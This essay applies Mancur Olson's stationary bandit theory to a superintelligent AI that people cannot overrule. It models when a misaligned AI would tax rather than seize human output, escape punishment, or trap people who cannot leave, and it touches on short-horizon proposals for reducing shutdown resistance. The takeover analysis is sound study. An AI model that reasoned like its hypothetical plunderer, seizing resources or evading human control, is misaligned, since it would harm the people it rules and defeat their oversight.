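# Olson's stationary bandit, and whether an AI with a stake in the economy would protect people

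## Olson's argument and the question it raises about AI

The stationary bandit theory explains why rulers who live off their subjects often protect them too. Mancur Olson (1932–1998), an American economist and political scientist at the University of Maryland, presented it in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He argued that a ruler who expects to collect a share of a society's output for many years has a selfish reason to keep that society productive. Olson used the idea to explain where governments came from and why stable democracies tend to outdo dictatorships economically over generations. More recently, Thompson (2025) applied it in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* to an AI system so much more capable than people that no human government could punish it. If nobody can force such a system to treat people well, its own interest in what they produce might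 restrain it. Whether it would depends largely on what such a ruler stands to lose.

### The warlord and the bandit

Olson's theory began with a puzzle he came across while reading about the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang (now spelled Feng Yuxiang). Warlords controlled much of China in the 1920s. Each led an armed band, conquered some territory, made himself its lord, taxed its people heavily and kept much of the money. Feng also used his army to an unusual extent against bandits, and he had defeated the sizeable force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Olson found this odd at first, because a bandit robs a village and soon leaves, while a warlord stays and robs it year after year.

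The history doesn't fit the puzzle neatly. White Wolf, whose real name was Bai Lang, was a farm laborer and salt-cart driver who became a bandit in the chaos around the revolution of 1911. According to The China Project's *White Wolf*, he had a few dozen men early in 1912 and more than 20,000 at his peak, and he ranged across five provinces before his death in August 1914. Feng fought him as an officer in the government's army, but the warlord period began only in 1916, and nobody in the 1920s had to choose between the two men. Not everyone feared White Wolf, either. A folk song praised him for robbing the rich and helping the poor, and there were stories that he shared stolen grain with the hungry. Newspapers abroad sided with his victims. The Wairarapa Daily Times' *The "White Wolf"* (1914) expressed pity for "the poor people who are now being driven from their homes".

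Feng was an unusual warlord as well. The Association for Asian Studies' *A Tale of Two Warlords* describes him as a Methodist convert whose troops sang hymns, paid for what they requisitioned and rarely abused civilians. The article's other warlord, Zhang Zongchang, governed Shandong province from 1925 to 1928 and wrecked its economy when he could have taxed it steadily. The provincial school system had collapsed by 1927, and the currency he printed was nearly worthless. People may therefore have preferred Feng partly because of who he was, and not just because he was a warlord rather than a bandit. Olson explained men like Zhang by arguing that when war leaves a ruler unsure which territory he will still hold, he has less reason to spare any of it, and in the extreme case he plunders as a bandit would. Even so, the story of Feng works better as an illustration of Olson's theory than as evidence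 for it.

### From roving to stationary bandit

Olson's solution to the puzzle begins with how each kind of robber affects people's willingness to work. A *roving bandit* takes everything and moves on, with no interest in what his victims produce later. He would gain nothing by leaving them seed grain, since the next band would take it. The victims stop growing or storing what someone is likely to steal, so the bandits also end up with little.

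A *stationary bandit* holds a territory, monopolizes theft there and takes a regular share as tax. A farmer under his rule knows in advance that he can keep the rest of his harvest, so it is worthwhile to plant more, save and invest. The bandit collects more from a portion of a large harvest than from the whole of a tiny one. Every subject is a source of income, so he has a reason to forbid anyone else to kill or maim them. He also has a reason to pay for other public goods, such as order, roads or disease control, which benefit everyone in the territory, as long as they raise taxable income by enough. None of this requires him to care about anybody, and Olson, alluding to Adam Smith, called it "the first blessing of the invisible hand".

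Olson thought that only small groups could establish a peaceful order by agreement, without a bandit. In a hunting band of fifty or a hundred people, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit from the peace it helps to keep. In a society of a million, a person who helps maintain public order bears the whole burden of that effort but gets only about a millionth of the benefit, so hardly anyone has a reason to contribute. In his account, large societies got their governments from whoever could organize the most violence.

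Olson calls the stationary bandit's motive an *encompassing interest*, a stake in a society's total income large enough that its holder gains by making the society more productive. He estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than one percent of the country's earning capacity. When it wins a favor that costs the country a lot, its own members bear almost none of the cost, so it has little reason to hold back. An autocrat who taxes the whole country bears a good part of any such loss himself, through lower tax revenue.

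### The king as owner of the country

Olson had met the same idea as a student, in a remark by an Italian villager. In 1958 the American political scientist Edward Banfield published *The Moral Basis of a Backward Society*, a study of Chiaromonte, a poor southern Italian village that he called Montegrano. Ferragina explains in *The Never-Ending Debate About The Moral Basis of a Backward Society* that Banfield thought the mark of a backward place was that its people attended to the present and did not plan for the future. The villagers assumed that anyone active in public life was secretly out for himself. They had some grounds for this. The R Street Institute's *How an idyllic Italian village was crippled by family-centrism* describes a secretary of the local monarchist party who became a communist and then declared himself a monarchist again.

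Banfield quoted a monarchist in this village who thought monarchy was the best form of government because a king owns his country. The monarchist said a king would look after it as a man looks after his own house, so "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it". It is easy to see why a ruler who would make repairs out of self-interest would appeal to people who expected public spirit from no one.

The argument jarred with Olson's democratic convictions, but he could not deny that an owner has a reason to keep his property in good order. Years later, he found his reply, which was that the villager had picked the wrong kind of owner. An autocrat resembles the owner of all the wealth in a country, "both tangible and human", rather than the owner of one house or even of all the houses.

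The owner of one house has to compete for tenants. Someone who owned every house could charge a monopoly rent, but the tenants would still own their labor. Someone who owned everything, including the people, could charge a monopoly price on all of it, and his tenants would have nowhere else to go. He would repair the wiring to increase his income, and for the same reason he would raise the rent until a further rise would bring in less. He would keep doing this even after he had enough to live on. Olson remarked that palaces were expensive, but that the heavier costs of autocrats came from their appetite for military power, international prestige and larger domains.

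### Stake and shared vulnerability

Olson also objected to the term "predatory state". A wolf preys on elk and does nothing for them, while a stationary bandit is more like a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle. Olson meant this as a point in favor of autocracy over anarchy, and it is a fair one. But the rancher is raising his cattle for sale or slaughter. He waters them because thin or dead animals bring him no money, and he does not go thirsty himself when they do.

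The rancher has a *stake* in the herd. A stake is a claim on what a society produces, regardless of who bears the harms within it. A landlord who lives in another city has a stake in his apartment block. If the heating fails and the tenants move out, he loses their rent, but he is not cold. *Shared vulnerability* means that the ruler suffers the same harms as the ruled, such as hunger, disease or bad law. A bus driver shares vulnerability with the passengers because a crash would hurt the driver too, whether or not the driver owns the bus.

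The villager's comparison doesn't separate having a stake in a house from being exposed to its dangers, because most people who own a house also sleep in it. Bad wiring could injure or kill such an owner, so he has a reason to fix it beyond the resale price. A landlord in another city has only the financial stake. He will repair whatever drives tenants away, but he may well leave damp that makes them ill if they cannot afford to move.

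Human kings shared some of their subjects' dangers, which put them somewhere between the landlord and the bus driver. They ate well during famines, but they could catch smallpox, and their children had to live in the country they left behind. An AI system does not eat or fall ill. It would share a few dangers with people, such as a war that destroyed power stations and data centers. But a stake in people's output would be its only selfish reason to protect them from most of what hurts them.

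### An AI that people cannot overrule

An *AI delegate* is an AI system that holds lasting authority to decide on people's behalf and is too capable for them to overrule. People could end up with one without losing a war. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes handing over trust, where the AI could ruin people if it chose to, from handing over decisions, where the AI in practice makes them even if a human signs. The draft compares the second to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbor, it would be more useful to study the Vizier than the king. Governments might accept such an arrangement because the AI is better at the job, or because they are in an arms race and every other option looks worse. Two rival states that do not trust each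 other might also trust an AI to enforce a treaty. The arrangement could also come about without any single decision. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes how many individually reasonable acts of delegation could add up to a loss of human agency.

Governments already delegate to experts. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that government agencies know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and that they may stray from their original goals. Administrative law has rules for dealing with this. But a legislature can rewrite an agency's mandate or abolish the agency, and according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the danger of AI is that people could permanently lose means like these. The ordinary checks may also depend on an unstated condition.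 Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern are of comparable intelligence. Without that, courts and elections might continue to exist but do very little to constrain those who govern.

People could not rely on a promise from the delegate. Olson observed that nobody can hold an autocrat to his word, because an autocrat is by definition someone whom no judge can overrule, and the same is true of an AI delegate. People's protection would therefore depend on the delegate's motives. Developers can try to build a system that cares about people, but they may fail, or be unable to tell whether they have succeeded. It would therefore be useful if the delegate had an interest in acting benevolently even if it cared for no one. Incentives already play a similar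 role inside companies. A commenter on the handoff draft noted that a firm's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and that shareholders spend little time watching them, but that employees have strong incentives not to do so. Employees, however, need their wages and have to answer to the courts.

Thompson is hopeful that a stake in human output could do the same for an AI delegate, arguing that even an AI that gave no weight to human welfare would, if it were patient, take only part of what people make, and that the stake would be enough to prevent catastrophe. A more guarded view is that the stake protects only output, so people might remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real say over their future. A related worry, about amoral, profit-maximizing AIs controlling most of the world's resources, appears in an essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research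 organization. Others hold that the stake stops protecting people once they are not needed, just as a rancher doesn't water cattle he has no use for. On this point Thompson relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worthwhile to leave a task to whoever gives up least by doing it, even when someone else is better at every task. Olson mentioned a case in which people were not worth ruling. Hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond his own subsistence to justify guarding him.

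The remaining position is that people could redesign the AI's stake. Olson argued that a ruling majority takes less from a society than an autocrat does because the majority lives on its own earnings as well as on taxes. This suggests that an AI delegate would treat people differently if its rewards depended on something other than a share of their output.

Each of these views assumes that a ruler with a stake will act on it. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that much of Olson's argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximizer, and he named Stalin and Mao as real stationary bandits who did not fit that description. Thompson assumes that a superintelligence would look for the most efficient means of reaching its final goal, whatever that goal was, which would make it more like Olson's calculating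 bandit than Stalin or Mao were.

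## The case that a long-term stake makes a ruler restrained

Suppose that a ruler does calculate, and cares only about his own income. McGuire and Olson (1996) formalized Olson's argument about such a ruler in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. Their ruler decides how heavily to tax and how much to spend on public goods, raising each until going further would leave him poorer.

### How much the ruler takes

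A ruler who taxes a country's yearly output Y at a rate t collects tY. He collects nothing at a rate of zero, and nothing at 100 percent, because nobody will work for a harvest they are certain to lose. The *revenue-maximizing tax rate* is somewhere in between, and above it output falls so much that he collects less. Olson credited the idea to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote about it in heavily taxed Austria-Hungary late in the First World War. Olson also thought that the medieval historian Ibn Khaldun had already sensed it.

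To find that rate, imagine that the ruler raises the tax by a small amount, Δt. On what people already produce, he collects an extra Y × Δt. But people now produce less. If output falls by ΔY, he loses t × ΔY of the tax he used to collect. He keeps raising the rate while the gain exceeds the loss, and stops when the two are equal:

Y × Δt = t × ΔY

The left side is the extra money he takes. Dividing both sides by t shows that, at the peak, each extra dollar he takes reduces the country's output by 1/t dollars.

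In Olson's example, the ruler collects the most revenue at a tax rate of one-third. At that rate, the last dollar of tax reduces national income by three dollars. The ruler would have collected a third of that, so he gains a dollar and loses a dollar, while his subjects are three dollars poorer. Just below that rate, he still gains slightly from raising the tax, so he will raise it even though it costs his subjects many times what he gains.

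This restraint is very limited, but Olson calculated that a lobby has even less. By the same arithmetic, a lobby that represents one percent of a country's earning capacity has no reason to stop until its favors cost the country a hundred times what it gains, whereas the ruler in the example stops when the country loses three times what he gains. Olson also thought that real autocrats had often collected all they could, and he named the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the later Roman Empire as examples.

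How much a ruler restrains his taxes depends on how easily his subjects can stop producing what he taxes. Grossman and Noh (1988), in *Proprietary Public Finance, Political Competition, and Reputation*, modeled people who divide their time between goods that the ruler can tax and goods that he can't, such as vegetables for their own table. A higher tax moves them toward the untaxed goods, and how far depends on α, the percentage by which taxable output rises when people spend one percent more time on it. Revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1 − α. If α is one-half, the ruler takes 50 percent. If α is one-quarter, taxable output shrinks less when the tax goes up, and he takes 75 percent.

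### How much the ruler spends

The tax rate also determines how much the ruler gains from public goods. His share of any extra national income, s, equals the tax rate t if he lives only on taxes. If he spends one more dollar on roads, he gets back s times whatever that dollar adds to national income. He gains as long as it adds more than 1/s dollars, so he follows the *reciprocal rule* and spends on public goods until the last dollar spent raises national income by 1/s dollars.

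A ruler who takes one-third of national income keeps spending until his last dollar raises that income by three dollars. He would build a $1 million bridge that raised national income by $4 million, because his share would be about $1.33 million. If the bridge would raise national income by only $2 million, his share would be about $667,000 and he would not build it, even though the country would gain twice what it cost.

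Azfar and McGuire, in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, write the ruler's whole problem in one line. He chooses t and G, his spending on public goods, to make tY − G as large as possible. At the best choice of each, a small change no longer helps him, which gives two conditions:

- for the tax rate, dY/dt = −Y/t
- for public goods, dY/dG = 1/t

The same t appears in both, and this is awkward for anyone who hopes that a bigger stake makes a better ruler. A ruler with a larger share gains more from a bridge. But an autocrat can enlarge his share only by taxing more, and the tax discourages the people who would use the bridge. (A ruling majority also earns its own living in the market, so it can have a large stake without a high tax.)

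Generous public works also don't prove that people are doing well. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, considered people who work longer hours when their incomes fall. A greedy ruler can then make them work more than they would under a perfectly benevolent government. Because roads and harbors are more productive when more people are working, he may even profit from building more of them than that government would.

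### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose potential output is 20√G, where G is the amount of public goods. More public goods always raise potential output, but each addition raises it by less than the one before. A tax rate t reduces actual output to (1 − t) × 20√G. If nobody provides any order, G is zero and so is output.

The autocrat keeps t(1 − t) × 20√G − G. Whatever he spends on public goods, he sets the tax rate t at one-half, because t(1 − t) is largest there. His revenue is then 5√G, which leaves him 5√G − G after he pays for public goods. One more unit of G brings in 5/(2√G), which equals its cost of 1 when √G is 2.5, so he spends 6.25. Potential output is 50, and the tax halves it to 25. His subjects keep 12.5, and he collects 12.5 and spends half of that on public goods. At this point one more unit of G would raise output by 2, which is 1 divided by one-half, as the reciprocal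 rule requires.

Now suppose the government taxes only to pay for public goods and wants people to keep as much as possible. Its budget has to balance, so G = t(1 − t) × 20√G, which means √G = 20t(1 − t). People keep (1 − t) of actual output, which is 400t(1 − t)³. This amount is largest when t is one-quarter.

| | No order | Autocrat | Tax pays only for public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | none | 50% | 25% |
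| Spending on public goods | 0 | 6.25 | 14.1 |
| Output | 0 | 25 | 56.3 |
| People keep | 0 | 12.5 | 42.2 |
| Ruler keeps | 0 | 6.25 | 0 |

People who had to choose between the autocrat and no order at all would be sensible to welcome him, but they would be giving up more than two-thirds of what they could have under a government that worked for them. His subjects are 29.7 worse off than under the better government, while he gains only 6.25. The rest of their loss is output that nobody produces, because the tax discourages work and the ruler underspends on public goods.

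Azfar and McGuire found that even a perfectly democratic local council with its own power to tax would not supply the missing public goods. In the illustration, if the council adds one percentage point to the tax, it collects about 0.25 and spends it on public goods, which raises output by 0.5. The extra tax lowers output by 0.5, so output is unchanged and people have paid another 0.25. The autocrat has already set taxes so high that any further tax would leave people worse off, unless the council is far better than he is at providing public goods.

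The exact figures depend on the formulas. Azfar and McGuire use the same kind of tax loss in their example and also arrive at a rate of 50 percent, but this kind of loss is steep. *Public production goods and excess tax burden*, a lecture chapter on a version of McGuire and Olson's model, treats it as the special case in which taxes do the most damage. If output fell more slowly as taxes rose, the autocrat would tax at a higher rate.

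The figure of zero for life without order is more questionable, because people produce something even in anarchy. *Proprietary Public Finance* (Skaperdas 2011) describes an imagined population that divides into producers and bandits. Each producer spends half his time guarding his crops and keeps half of what he grows in the remaining time, so he ends up with a quarter of what he could make in safety. Bandits do equally well, since otherwise people would change occupation. A ruler then takes over and hires a fifth of the population as guards. The bandits disappear, and total output rises by 60 percent. The ruler takes the entire increase, so everyone else still has a quarter.

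Producers can fare even worse if the ruler is better than the bandits at taking things. In one version of the model, they then spend two-thirds of their time protecting their output from him and end up with 4/27, or about 15 percent, of what they could make in safety, compared with 25 percent under anarchy.

The two models disagree because McGuire and Olson assume that the ruler keeps to the tax he sets, which Skaperdas doubts. A ruler with enough guards to defeat the bandits can use the same guards to collect more than he announced. His subjects know this, so they waste effort defending themselves against him. Both sides would gain if the subjects could safely believe his announcement and go back to work. Olson thinks they sometimes can, because the ruler expects to still be in power next year.

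### The planning horizon

Skaperdas points out that McGuire and Olson's model does not include time. Azfar and McGuire say that in their version, as in the original, no government seizes capital such as buildings and machines to raise money quickly. They justify this by assuming either that rulers look indefinitely far ahead or that there is no capital to seize. The arguments for why a long reign makes a ruler gentler are instead in Olson's 1993 article and in Grossman and Noh's work.

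Economists describe a *planning horizon*, how far ahead someone counts gains and losses, with a discount factor between 0 and 1. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.5 treats a dollar next year as worth 50 cents now, and a dollar the year after as worth 25 cents. Suppose a mill is worth $100 and pays $6 a year in tax, starting now. All its future taxes are worth 6/(1 − 0.5), or $12, to this ruler, so he gains much more by seizing the mill. To a ruler with a discount factor of 0.95, the taxes are worth $120, so he leaves the mill alone. Olson explains confiscation by this reasoning, arguing that a ruler who expects a short reign gains by taking any asset that will yield less in tax during that reign than it is worth today.

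The calculation leaves out the main cost of seizing the mill, however. Even a patient ruler might do better still by seizing it, selling it to someone else and taxing the new owner, but the prospect that nobody would build another mill ought to stop him. Olson also argues that subjects who fear expropriation invest less, so the ruler collects less from them in the long run. A ruler who doesn't expect to be in power that long can ignore this loss.

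Besides seizing mills, such a ruler gains by refusing to repay his debts and by printing money that he can spend before prices rise. He has no reason to enforce a twenty-year loan between two of his subjects, since the benefits of reliable lending will come after he has gone. Olson thought the cases of kings and dictators who had confiscated property, defaulted or debased their coinage were "almost beyond counting". At the extreme, a ruler who has no reason to consider future output has the same incentives as a roving bandit.

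This gives subjects a selfish reason to mean it when they say "long live the king". It may also partly explain the appeal of dynasties. A king's son is almost never the most talented person for the job, but a king who cares what his son inherits will count gains that come after his own death. An agreed heir also reduces the risk of a struggle over the succession. An absolute ruler cannot tolerate any group strong enough to choose his successor, because the same group could remove him. When he dies, there may be nobody with the power to settle who comes next, and people who foresee a struggle will be slow to invest.

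Secure borders help as well. Olson noted that the earliest states arose mainly on farmland surrounded by desert, mountains or sea, where a ruler could defend what he held and expect to keep it.

Even a patient ruler struggles to persuade people that he is patient. No court can hold him to a promise never to confiscate their property, and he may be sincere today but find next year that his generals are plotting or that his only heir has died. His subjects can foresee this, so they invest less than they would if they trusted him completely. Olson admitted that his basic model was somewhat too optimistic because it assumed that the ruler looks indefinitely far ahead and that everyone believes he does.

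Elected politicians may have even shorter time horizons than dictators. But in a secure democracy, courts continue to enforce contracts when the government changes, and people set up trusts for their great-grandchildren without asking who will be in office. Under an autocrat, the security of contracts depends instead on the ruler's own patience.

### When a promise is believable

Grossman and Noh worked out how far patience can restrain a ruler. In their model, people decide how much to produce before they know how much the ruler will take. Once the harvest is in, he could seize the whole year's output, but people would then expect him to do it again and would produce nothing taxable while he remained in power.

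Let p be the ruler's chance of still being in power a year later. It serves as his discount factor, because a tax he is no longer around to collect is worth nothing to him. If he keeps his promise and collects a share t of output Y every year, his expected income is:

tY + p × tY + p² × tY + … = tY/(1 − p)

If he breaks his promise, he gets Y once. Keeping it is at least as profitable when tY/(1 − p) is no less than Y, which simplifies to:

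t ≥ 1 − p

The lowest tax rate he can believably promise is therefore 1 − p. A ruler with a 90 percent chance of surviving each year can promise a rate as low as 10 percent, but one with a 20 percent chance cannot promise less than 80 percent. If the second ruler announced a rate of 50 percent, people would correctly expect him to take everything.

The insecure ruler suffers from this too. Suppose that output falls in proportion to the tax, as in the worked example, and that potential output is 100. At a 50 percent tax, people produce 50 and he collects 25. At 80 percent, they produce 20, he collects 16, and they keep 4. He would gladly promise the lower rate if people could believe him. Grossman and Noh argue that a ruler can tax beyond the revenue peak without being stupid, because his own insecurity makes such a promise impossible to believe.

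The result supports Olson on the point Skaperdas questioned. A ruler who expects to rule for long enough can keep to his tax without a judge to make him. But the result depends heavily on what people do after a betrayal. In this model they never trust that ruler again, and they can hold out because they can live on what they produce outside his reach. If hunger or force drove them back to taxable work within a year or two, he would lose less by confiscating, so the lowest rate he could believably promise would be higher.

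### What an undying AI would change

An AI delegate would have some of the qualities that Olson's subjects wanted in a king. Thompson's argument depends on the AI being patient. Old age would not shorten its reign, and it would not need an heir to make it care about the next century. If no rival threatened its territory, it would also have no reason to take all it could from a province before losing it.

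But a ruler's discount factor in Grossman and Noh's model is his chance of remaining in power, and he can lose power, along with all future tax revenue, decades before he dies. People could not depose an AI delegate, but a rival AI or a more capable successor with different goals might. An AI that expected this within five years would have about as little reason for restraint as an elderly king without children.

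A long life also does not make anyone care about the distant future. A system that aims to maximize some quantity by the end of December has no reason to leave anything for January, even if its hardware would last for decades. According to *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), one new thing about superintelligent agents would be that they could plan, negotiate and commit over horizons that human institutions cannot track. But an AI could be able to plan a thousand years ahead without caring what happens then. The paper's claim does suggest that people would have trouble finding out whether it cared. The paper concludes that reactive regulation would always lag behind such agents.

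A long-lived AI's promises would be harder to believe than its lifespan might suggest. People would need to know that it valued the future and that it would lose more than it gained from confiscation, though they would not need to think it was honest. But an AI that planned to take everything in twenty years would have good reason to behave until then exactly like one that never would. Waiting to find out would not help, because by then it would be too late to invest elsewhere. The threat to stop producing would restrain the AI only while it wanted what people produced.

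Some of the restraint in Olson's argument comes from the ruler not knowing how much each person could pay, so better information could weaken it further. McGuire considers a ruler who can charge each subject a fixed sum that doesn't depend on what the subject earns. People keep every additional dollar they earn, so the charge doesn't discourage extra work and the ruler has no need to hold back. The ruler raises it until people reach the lowest standard of living at which he can stay in power. McGuire calls this unrealistic, because it would take perfect and costless information about everyone. Olson believed that Stalin had nevertheless found a way of charging people different implicit tax rates, which let his regime take a larger share of output than any before it. An AI that kept detailed records of what each person could do would come closer to McGuire's ruler than Stalin did. If people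 could not remove it, the risk of rebellion would not limit how much it took either.

Even a perfectly patient AI whose promises people fully believed would have no reason to tax below the rate that raises the most revenue. In Grossman and Noh's model with that rate at 50 percent, raising a ruler's yearly chance of survival from one-fifth to one-half lowers his tax from 80 percent to 50. Raising it to nearly one has no further effect if nobody competes with him for power. His tax falls lower only if his survival depends on how well people expect to live under him, because he then gives up some revenue to keep his position. People do best when the political system is both stable and competitive. An AI delegate could be stable, but people could not vote it out or replace it with someone who promised lower taxes.

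## The case applied to an all-powerful AI

Thompson puts an AI in the position of Olson's bandit, in a model he presented in November 2025 and revised in June 2026. He takes its pessimistic assumptions from AI safety researchers. The AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its designers intended, and it gives human welfare no weight at all. It also wants resources, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. In a famous example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into them. Thompson's AI also wants to make paperclips, and for that it needs zinc, which people own.

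Researchers studying this danger have mostly looked for ways to give an AI better goals. Thompson instead accepts the AI's goals as they are and asks when it would gain more by leaving people something than by taking everything. He uses zinc as an example but thinks the same reasoning applies to computer chips, human labor or political power. He considers four situations, making the AI harder to restrain in each one.

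### When people can punish the AI

The AI can steal the zinc or buy it at the market price with money, effort or computing power. Stealing takes fewer resources. But the government in this situation is still strong enough to take the zinc back and punish the AI, perhaps with a fine, a limit on its electricity or the loss of its internet access. The punishment would leave the AI worse off than if it had bought the zinc.

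Whether the AI steals depends on whether people would carry out the threat. Suppose a theft costs people 30, and recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost them 20. They would punish it, and the AI can predict this, so it pays for the zinc. If the theft costs them only 10, punishing it isn't worth 20, and the AI steals. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

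An AI that knew these costs could steal 19 at a time without ever being punished. Thompson's government deals with the AI only once, so it has no reason to punish a small theft to deter the next one. A real government might punish small thefts for that reason, but neither government could punish an AI delegate.

### When people can leave

Thompson next supposes that the AI can evade or undo any punishment, but that equally strong AIs control the neighboring territories and each can steal only in its own. People can move some of their zinc production to a neighbor's territory, and they leave for good if the local AI ever takes everything. This gives the AI a reason to *skim*, which means taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that people stay.

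The threat to leave works only if people would lose less under the neighbor than by staying. Thompson suggests that the neighbor might take less because it has little use for zinc, or because it is more benevolent. The second reason assumes a kindness that the rest of his model doesn't need. The local AI can also take more when moving is expensive, because people will stay as long as they lose less to skimming than they would by leaving.

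Curtis Yarvin, an American blogger who used the name Mencius Moldbug, had already placed similar hopes in competition between rulers. According to *Moldbug Sold Out*, he wanted a patchwork of autocratic city-states with few barriers to moving between them. In *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), Scott Alexander doubted that people would move often enough to discipline their rulers. Americans can move to another state by driving there and renting a room, but very few do so for political reasons, because their property, friends, families and jobs keep them where they are. People might be quicker to leave an AI that took all they had, but an AI that could defeat any government could probably also stop them from leaving.

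### When people have nowhere to go

Thompson then considers a case where people can't leave for a rival AI, either because one AI is far stronger than the others or because the AIs have agreed not to compete. The AI now has an encompassing interest in what these people produce.

It can take from them in two ways:

- It can seize everything. This brings it S now but only s in each later period, because people who have lost everything produce much less.
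- It can tax. This brings it T in every period, because people keep enough to make further work worthwhile.

S is larger than T, which is larger than s. The AI could also buy the zinc, but Thompson assumes this would bring it even less than s, so it never does.

The choice depends on the AI's discount factor, δ. Taxing forever is worth:

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

Seizing everything now and taking whatever people produce afterwards is worth:

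S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

The AI taxes if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, which rearranges to:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose that S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. If the AI seizes everything, it gains an extra 60 now and loses 30 in every later period. The inequality becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if δ is at least two-thirds.

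| Discount factor | Value of taxing forever | Value of seizing everything | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | Seizes |
| 2/3 | 120 | 120 | Is indifferent |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | Taxes |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | Taxes |

Grossman and Noh's condition for a believable promise is a special case of this one. If people produce nothing taxable after a seizure, s is zero and the AI taxes rather than seizes when δ is at least 1 − T/S. T/S is the tax rate, so a ruler who takes 40 percent needs a discount factor of at least 0.6.

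The result is sensitive to s. If hunger or threats kept people working after a seizure, so that s was 30 instead of 10, the AI would need a discount factor of about 0.86 before it preferred to tax. If s reached 40, it would never tax, however patient it was, because it could take everything now and still collect as much later as it would have by taxing. People are protected because they produce less after losing everything, so a ruler who could prevent that drop would have no reason to hold back.

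The inequality is also easiest to satisfy when the tax is heaviest. If the AI could tax away 90 out of 100 without discouraging people from working, it would need a discount factor of only 0.11. Thompson doesn't work out how large T would be. He shows that a patient AI would take less than everything, but what it left people could be generous or barely enough to keep them working.

Thompson suggests that the AI might limit itself further. Human rulers have sometimes given up some discretion so that their subjects would invest more. An AI could likewise adopt a fixed tax schedule, a legal process before taking anything or a cap on its share. If it collects 40 from an output of 100, and a believable cap of 30 percent would raise output to 150, it would collect 45 and both sides would gain. But a cap is hard to believe when nobody can punish the AI for breaking it. He mentions no way to solve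 this problem, though an AI might be able to rewrite its own goals or give another AI the power to punish it.

### How patient the AI would be

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to satisfy the inequality easily. A digital system can be backed up, so nearly all of its existence would lie in the future, and he infers that it would give the future far more weight than a human ruler does.

The patience that 0.67 requires depends on the length of a period, which in this model is how long the AI can go on taking everything before output falls. If a period is one year, 0.67 is a low bar, because an AI with that discount factor would accept $67 today in place of $100 next year, which is very impatient by human standards. If mines and factories kept running for ten years after the seizures began, the AI would have to value a dollar ten years away at 67 cents or more. That is equivalent to valuing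 a dollar one year away at about 96 cents, which takes considerably more patience.

Investment could also make an AI behave impatiently even if it cared equally about every century. Suppose it could double its resources in each period by using zinc to build machines that build more machines. One unit of zinc now would then be worth two units in the next period, and the AI would compare taxing with seizing as if its discount factor were 0.5. With the numbers in the table, it would seize everything, because investing early would get it more of what it wanted in the distant future. Thompson's argument from a long lifespan doesn't account for this. The effect would matter most while the AI was growing quickly, which is probably when people would first come under its rule.

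Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave and the AI is impatient. His own model gives less support than this to the idea that being able to leave protects people. The same inequality determines whether an AI skims people who can leave and whether it taxes people who cannot. An impatient AI therefore takes everything from both groups, and those who can leave do so only after it has robbed them. The prospect of their departure may reduce s and make the AI slightly more careful. If s fell from 10 to zero in the example, the AI would need a discount factor of 0.6 instead of 0.67 to hold back. People who can leave also lose less in later years, but they still depend on the AI's patience to avoid the initial seizure.

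The emphasis on patience leads Thompson to criticize a proposal to make AIs safer by giving them short-term interests. Some researchers, including Joe Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley, have suggested that such AIs would be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that was already powerful would have more reason to plunder. They may both be right, since an AI that cares only about this week has little reason to spend years gaining control of a country, but if it came to power anyway, it would have no reason to spare anything for next week. The value of short-sightedness therefore depends largely on how reliably it would keep an AI from gaining power.

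### When the AI has only one chance to take

Thompson ends with an AI that has no long-term stake in people. If many powerful AIs each had a weak hold on the same supply of zinc, each might expect only one opportunity to take it. Such an AI would have no reason to tax, because it would not expect to collect again. Thompson takes a solution from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. People can protect themselves by producing only what they need to survive, because nobody can steal goods that have not been produced yet.

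Suppose that stealing a full stockpile would bring the AI 100, buying zinc would bring it 50, ignoring people would bring it 40, and robbing people who produce only for themselves would bring it 10. People don't build up a stockpile, because the AI would steal it. The AI could still rob them for 10, but it would gain more by ignoring them. It could also pay them in advance to make zinc. Once it has paid, they deliver the zinc, because otherwise it will take what little they have.

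The AI has to wait for this zinc, so the 50 is worth less to it than 50 now. Waiting is worthwhile if 50β is at least 40, where β is the AI's discount factor for the delay, so β must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI ignores people and leaves them at subsistence.

Thompson describes people's welfare as getting worse with each situation he considers, but the outcomes in his model do not follow that order. People whom a patient AI pays in advance get the full benefit of trade, their best possible outcome. People trapped under a patient AI with a long-term stake pay tax and get nothing in return. Even an impatient AI with one chance to take leaves people with what they produce for themselves, whereas an impatient AI that has them trapped takes everything. The numbers in separate models may not be strictly comparable, but the difference seems to come mainly from what Thompson allows people to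 do. They decide how much to produce before an AI with only one chance acts, but they make no decisions when they are trapped.

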